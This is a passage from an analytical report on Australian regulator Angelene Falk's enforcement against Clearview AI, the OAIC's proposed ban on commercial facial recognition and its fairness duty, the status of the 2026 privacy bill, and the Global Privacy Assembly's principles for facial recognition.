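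The British half of the investigation ran into the same problem. The UK regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned both, ruling that UK data protection law did not apply to Clearview's data processing, according to Panopticon's *Clearview AI succeeds in jurisdictional appeal before the First-tier Tribunal* (2023), written by barristers who had acted for the company. The regulator then sought permission to appeal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

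### Why the regulator stopped pursuing Clearview

Falk's orders were now secure, but her office still had to find out whether Clearview had obeyed them. The office did not trust Clearview's assurance that it had stopped collecting Australian images, according to Panichi (2023) in *Clearview clashed with Australian regulator over image-gathering proof, court documents reveal*. In early 2024 Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said it was impossible to tell whether the database contained a picture of "an Australian citizen or resident", according to How in *OAIC won’t pursue Clearview AI further on privacy breach*.

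If that is true, it is a serious problem for the order as well as for the company. Falk had told Clearview to delete images it had collected from individuals in Australia, but you can't tell from a face where someone lives. Clearview could perhaps have deleted everything that came from Australian servers, but that would have missed Australians whose photos were stored elsewhere.

In May 2024 Senator David Shoebridge asked whether Clearview had complied. Kind, by then Privacy Commissioner, said the question was "not easily answered" because the company was not in Australia and checking was a technical matter. According to a later written answer, Clearview still had to confirm its compliance, and the commissioner would consider the next steps.

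Emails that the OAIC later released under freedom of information law show that Falk, who was still head of the agency, and Kind had asked in April what it would cost to have a court enforce the determination. The office's lawyers estimated A$550,000 if Clearview fought the case and A$210,000 if it did not. A contested case might take one to two years or more to reach judgment. The office had already paid the security company CyberCX A$20,000 for an expert report.

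Winning might not have achieved much either. In June 2024 Clearview settled an American class action by offering the plaintiffs a share of the company's value, and the mediator said the company could not have paid a court judgment. The OAIC's papers also included a Federal Court decision from the previous month, in which a judge had refused to extend an order requiring the social media company X to hide a video of a stabbing from users worldwide. Experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce such an order. The case was a reasonable warning that an Australian regulator might struggle to make an American company comply, although it concerned a different law and a much broader demand, since X had to block posts for everyone and Clearview only had to delete Australian data.

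By 1 July OAIC staff were referring to a decision not to seek enforcement in court, and one official wrote that the lawyers saw a "lack of practical benefit" in further action. An early draft of the office's public statement on the decision mentioned the difficulty of using its powers across borders and the limits of the available technology. On 14 August, the day before her term ended, Falk advised Kind to "keep this simple" and suggested a shorter version that cited the cases against Clearview around the world and said the office would concentrate on websites' responsibilities and on companies that train generative AI.

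A week later, the OAIC (2024) published a statement, mostly in Kind's words. She said that several regulators had already investigated Clearview, that it had faced a class action in the United States, and that she was "not satisfied that further action is warranted" for the time being. She called Clearview's past practices troubling and stressed that Falk's determination still stood. The statement left out the cost estimates, the cross-border problem and the doubts about technology.

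Dropping the case was defensible for an office with thousands of complaints waiting, but its explanation was less defensible. Investigations in other countries don't show whether Clearview deleted Australians' pictures, and the office did not say in its statement whether the company had done so.

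## What new rules did Falk seek in Australia and abroad?

Each of Falk's rulings bound only one organisation, and came after the cameras or the scraper had collected people's images. On 23 December 2021, a week after the AFP ruling, her office asked the government to change the law. The OAIC's *Privacy Act Review* (2021), a submission of more than 200 pages with Falk's name on the cover, responded to a discussion paper from the Attorney-General's Department. A year earlier, in its submission on the review's issues paper, the office had argued for a general duty of fairness and a ban on some practices.

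### A ban on commercial face searches

The OAIC wanted Parliament to prohibit the commercial use of automated biometric systems for one-to-many matching, with limited exceptions in the public interest. The ban would have covered faces, fingerprints, irises and the way a person walks or types, all of which fall under the OAIC's definition of biometrics. It would not have covered one-to-one matching, which the OAIC considered generally less invasive, or use by police and other government bodies. The formal recommendation mentions only "automated biometric identification systems" in commercial use, so it can sound broader than the explanation before it.

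The OAIC's main reason was that notice and consent offer little protection against a system that works on anyone who walks into a room. Such a system may collect large amounts of biometric information without people's involvement or even their knowledge. The OAIC added that this information can reveal a person's age, sex or ethnicity. It also cited inaccuracy, bias and the risk that stalkers would use the technology if it became widely available.

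Most of these dangers apply equally when the police run the system. The office justified treating companies differently by saying that law enforcement or public safety might sometimes outweigh the loss of privacy, whereas commercial one-to-many matching would "rarely be reasonably necessary or proportionate". It also cited its 2020 survey, in which 58% of Australians were comfortable with police using facial recognition and video surveillance to identify suspects and 23% were uncomfortable. But a false match by the police can lead to an arrest, which is usually worse than being turned away from a shop, so who operates a system is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do.

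Some rules would still have applied to government systems. The office also proposed a list of restricted practices, including large-scale handling of sensitive information, which would presumably have covered a national database of faces. An organisation doing anything on the list would have to identify and reduce the risks and get an independent audit from time to time.

Under the proposed ban, regulations would specify who could use an exception, in what circumstances, and what they could do with the information. The office preferred regulations because the government can change them more easily than an Act. It did not want to rely on its own guidance, which it cannot enforce.

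The ban's effect would have depended heavily on those exceptions, and the office did not say whether catching violent shoplifters should be one. Even so, under the 2021 proposal Bunnings would have needed the government to make an exception before it turned on its cameras. In fact, it turned them on first and defended them years later.

The submission also proposed a ban on scraping personal information from online platforms, with possible exceptions for journalism, research and search engines. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps to prevent scraping, because it isn't always possible to find out who is doing it. In hindsight, the duty on platforms looks more useful than the ban. Falk's office later struggled to check whether Clearview had obeyed an order, and a second prohibition would not have made it easier to enforce the law against the company.

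### Why wasn't consent enough?

The office's most important proposal was a duty to collect, use and disclose personal information fairly and reasonably, which it called "a new keystone of the Privacy Act". The duty would apply to all personal information, from loyalty card data to faceprints.

The OAIC thought it "unrealistic and unfair" to expect people to understand every privacy policy and protect themselves. Much of school, work and social life had moved online, so people who refused a service's terms could miss out on things they needed. Companies could also use consent to justify objectively unfair practices. The office compared the new duty to a safety standard, which protects people whether or not they have read the instructions.

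Whether a practice was fair and reasonable would depend on factors including what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the information was, the risk of unjustified harm, and whether the benefits were proportionate to the loss of privacy. The office wanted these factors weighed together, not treated as separate tests that an organisation had to pass, so that the same rule could restrict the use of faceprints more tightly than the use of a mailing list.

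The office suggested adding a factor for harm to society. It gave the example of political targeting, which might affect how people take part in elections even if no single voter could show much harm. The same argument applies to face surveillance. Falk had said in the Clearview ruling that people who think they are being watched may feel less free.

The office opposed making transparency a separate factor because it worried companies would think that disclosing a practice made it fair. A clear notice might affect what people expected, but telling shoppers about a face scan would not show that the shop needed the scan.

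For facial recognition, Falk's office cited a 2021 opinion by the UK regulator on live systems in public places. The British fairness rule had allowed that regulator to consider the technology's effectiveness, accuracy and bias, and whether its use was necessary. Falk had already applied a proportionality test to 7-Eleven under the existing Act, so the proposal would have written much of her approach into the law and extended it to how organisations use and share information.

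### Should the limits apply to government?

The Australian Human Rights Commission had taken a different position in May 2021, calling for specific legislation on facial recognition and other biometric technology. It wanted a moratorium, until that legislation existed, on federal, state and territory governments using the technology in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or where the risk to human rights was high, as in policing.

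The commission's moratorium would have temporarily stopped some government uses, while Falk's office, the OAIC, wanted a lasting ban on most commercial ones. A country could have adopted both. The OAIC's submission described the moratorium without endorsing it, and the office's own proposal did not rule out police use of live facial recognition.

In September 2022, the University of Technology Sydney published a model law on facial recognition by Nicholas Davis, Lauren Perry and Edward Santow. Santow had been Human Rights Commissioner when the commission called for the moratorium. The model law would require anyone developing or using facial recognition to assess its risk, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It would prohibit high-risk uses unless an exception applied, and set special rules for police.

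The model law deals better with a dangerous government system because its limits depend on risk, not on who owns the cameras. Falk's ban would have been simpler to apply to a shop, because the shop would not have had to grade its own system's risk, which it has an obvious reason to understate.

Falk's office cooperated with the government on its own face-matching plans, which included a national system for matching driver's licence photos. In its 2021 submission, the office said she had "engaged closely with Government" on its identity-matching services and acknowledged the work that had gone into them.

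Parliament gave these services a legal basis in the Identity Verification Services Act 2023. The Act allows one-to-one matching to check a person's claimed identity, but restricts one-to-many matching to protecting people with a legally assumed or protected identity, such as undercover officers and witnesses. This limits government more tightly than Falk's office proposed in 2021. The Act and the proposal make the same distinction between the two kinds of matching, but that doesn't show that the Act's distinction came from her advice.

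### What did the office want for AI?

In August 2023 Falk's office, the OAIC, responded to a government discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. It argued that the government should strengthen existing laws before considering a separate regime for AI (OAIC, 2023). The Privacy Act already applied when a company used personal information to train, test or run an AI system, and the office thought the proposed fairness duty would deal with many of the risks.

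The office gave two examples of what might break that duty. A bank's AI might infer new facts about a loan applicant and use them in its decision when the applicant did not expect this. An AI system might also use people's personal information to show them different prices for the same product. The office said only that these practices "may" be unfair or unreasonable, so it was not asking for a ban on either.

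The other main limit the office sought was a compulsory privacy impact assessment before any activity with a high privacy risk. Federal agencies already had to do this, and the office wanted to extend the rule to every organisation covered by the Act. It suggested that companies could use some of the same work for any future AI impact assessment, so they would not have to answer similar questions twice.

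The 2023 submission mentioned facial recognition only once, as a way to unlock a phone, and did not repeat the call to ban commercial one-to-many matching. This does not show that Falk had changed her mind, because the discussion paper was about AI in general. The 2021 submission is therefore the right source for the proposed ban, while the 2023 submission is better evidence of how her office wanted to regulate AI.

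### What has become law?

By early December 2026, Parliament had enacted some of the enforcement measures that Falk's office sought, but neither the ban nor the fairness duty.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on commercial one-to-many biometric matching | Not law, and not in the 2026 draft bill |
| Ban on scraping personal information from online platforms | Not law, and not in the draft |
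| Duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably | Not law, but in the draft |
| Compulsory impact assessments for private companies' high-risk projects | Not law, and not in the draft |
| Right to sue over serious invasions of privacy | Law since the 2024 amendments |
| Direct right to sue over breaches of the Privacy Act | Not law, and not in the draft |
| Stronger enforcement powers | Partly law, through amendments in 2022 and 2024 |

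The 2022 amendments raised the penalties for serious or repeated breaches and gave the OAIC greater powers to share information. Hall & Wilcox's *Privacy Act reforms* (2026) lists two changes from 2024: a statutory tort, which lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy, and further enforcement powers. The tort may help someone who finds out that a company has misused their face, but it is less useful to people who never discover that they were scanned.

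The commercial ban was dropped early. In its report on the review, which contained 116 proposals, the Attorney-General's Department instead suggested that the government consider stricter risk assessments for facial recognition as part of the new rule on impact assessments. But Sparke Helmore's *A new era for privacy in Australia* (2026) points out that the draft bill leaves out that rule too, although the government had agreed to it.

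The draft bill that Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released for consultation on 31 August 2026 kept the fairness duty. Rowland said in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) that the duty would mean companies could "no longer justify collecting more information than they need". According to Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026), the government intended to introduce legislation before the end of the year.

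The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* adopts almost directly an argument Falk used against 7-Eleven. Under a note to the new definition of personal information, someone can be identifiable without being named if the information allows others to recognise them or single them out.

In other respects the draft is weaker than what her office wanted. The office had asked Parliament to add the fairness duty to the existing rules, including the rule that collection must be reasonably necessary, but the draft replaces those rules. An organisation would have to consider whether a practice related to its functions and whether it could manage with less information, but "reasonably necessary" would no longer be a separate condition for collecting a faceprint. That condition was central to the 7-Eleven ruling. The same facts might well fail the new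 test, since the risk must still be proportionate to the benefit, but a regulator would have to weigh that against several other factors.

The draft includes transparency among those factors, despite the office's objection, but not harm to society. It covers the effect on the individual whose information is involved, so it's hard to see how a commissioner could take into account Falk's concern about people who feel watched.

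The exceptions matter even more for shops. The fairness test would not apply if an organisation had reason to suspect unlawful activity related to its functions and reasonably believed that it needed the information to take appropriate action. Bunnings relied on an earlier version of this exception, and the new wording makes clear that the suspect can be anyone. A shop that qualified would not need consent or have to pass the fairness test. At present, a shop that doesn't need consent must still collect information by fair means.

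In its 2023 submission, Falk's office noted an exception to the fairness duty for practices that a law requires or authorises. The draft goes well beyond that by also exempting police forces and other enforcement bodies when they collect information they reasonably believe is reasonably necessary for their work, or directly related to it.

The draft might also help companies that scrape photos from public web pages, as Clearview did. It would let an organisation collect sensitive information without consent from a publicly available document, even one that people can see only after creating an account, and a scraping company could argue that this exception covered it. The company would still have to show that the collection was fair and reasonable, and Falk's reasons in the Clearview case suggest that it should fail. But if Parliament passes the exception unchanged, regulators may no longer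 be able to rely on lack of consent. They may have to win the argument about fairness that they lost in 2023 under a narrower rule.

### The international principles

Falk's office also sought common rules abroad. In October 2020, the OAIC and the UK Information Commissioner's Office presented a resolution on facial recognition to the Global Privacy Assembly. Falk chaired the assembly's strategic direction subcommittee, but that doesn't show that she drafted the resolution.

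The 2020 resolution accepted that facial recognition could benefit security and public safety, but warned of unlawful surveillance and biased results. It called for privacy by design, and said organisations should not use the technology where a less intrusive method would reasonably suffice. It also assigned two of the Assembly's working groups to write more detailed principles. The working groups reviewed the research and consulted Assembly members, developers, users and civil society groups.

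The result was the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022), adopted that October. The OAIC was one of seven sponsors, and another 16 authorities co-sponsored it. The six principles require:

- a clear lawful basis;
- reasonableness, necessity and proportionality;
- protection of human rights;
- transparency towards the people affected;
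- accountability;
- respect for all other data protection principles, such as privacy by design and deleting information when it is no longer needed.

The second principle is the most demanding. An organisation should establish its goal and show that facial recognition can achieve it and that less intrusive means can't reasonably do the same. Convenience alone doesn't justify using the technology. Falk had taken the same view of 7-Eleven a year earlier, but regulators in several countries use this kind of test, so the similarity doesn't prove that she supplied the wording.

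The organisation should do this work before it buys or develops a system, so that money already spent doesn't influence the answer. It should also decide how to measure the benefits and when they would be too small to justify continuing. 7-Eleven could not have met that standard because it had no count of its fake survey answers.

One-to-many matching also needs a clear public interest, and "commercial gain will not by itself" usually count as one. The words "by itself" leave room for a shop that wants to protect its staff, even if it also saves money. The Global Privacy Assembly thought one-to-one matching might be easier to justify with people's meaningful consent, and wanted organisations to offer a non-biometric alternative where possible.

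The Assembly warned that many jurisdictions don't consider it lawful or fair to build a face database by scraping images from public websites. It said organisations should not assume they can turn a public photo into a biometric template without the person's knowledge and consent or some other lawful basis.

The principles also call for impact assessments. Organisations should tell the people affected how they have assessed and reduced the risks. They should check whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups than others, and whether it might deter people from speaking or meeting freely. If a system is likely to affect a marginalised group in particular, the organisation should consult the group's representatives. Police should treat a match as a possible lead, not conclusive evidence.

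None of this is binding. The principles set out what organisations "should" do, though many repeat existing legal duties in some members' countries. They don't cover what governments should put in their laws. The Assembly noted that all the data protection authorities in the European Economic Area had proposed bans on recognising people's features in public spaces, but it did not call for one itself. Falk's office had gone further in a submission ten months earlier.
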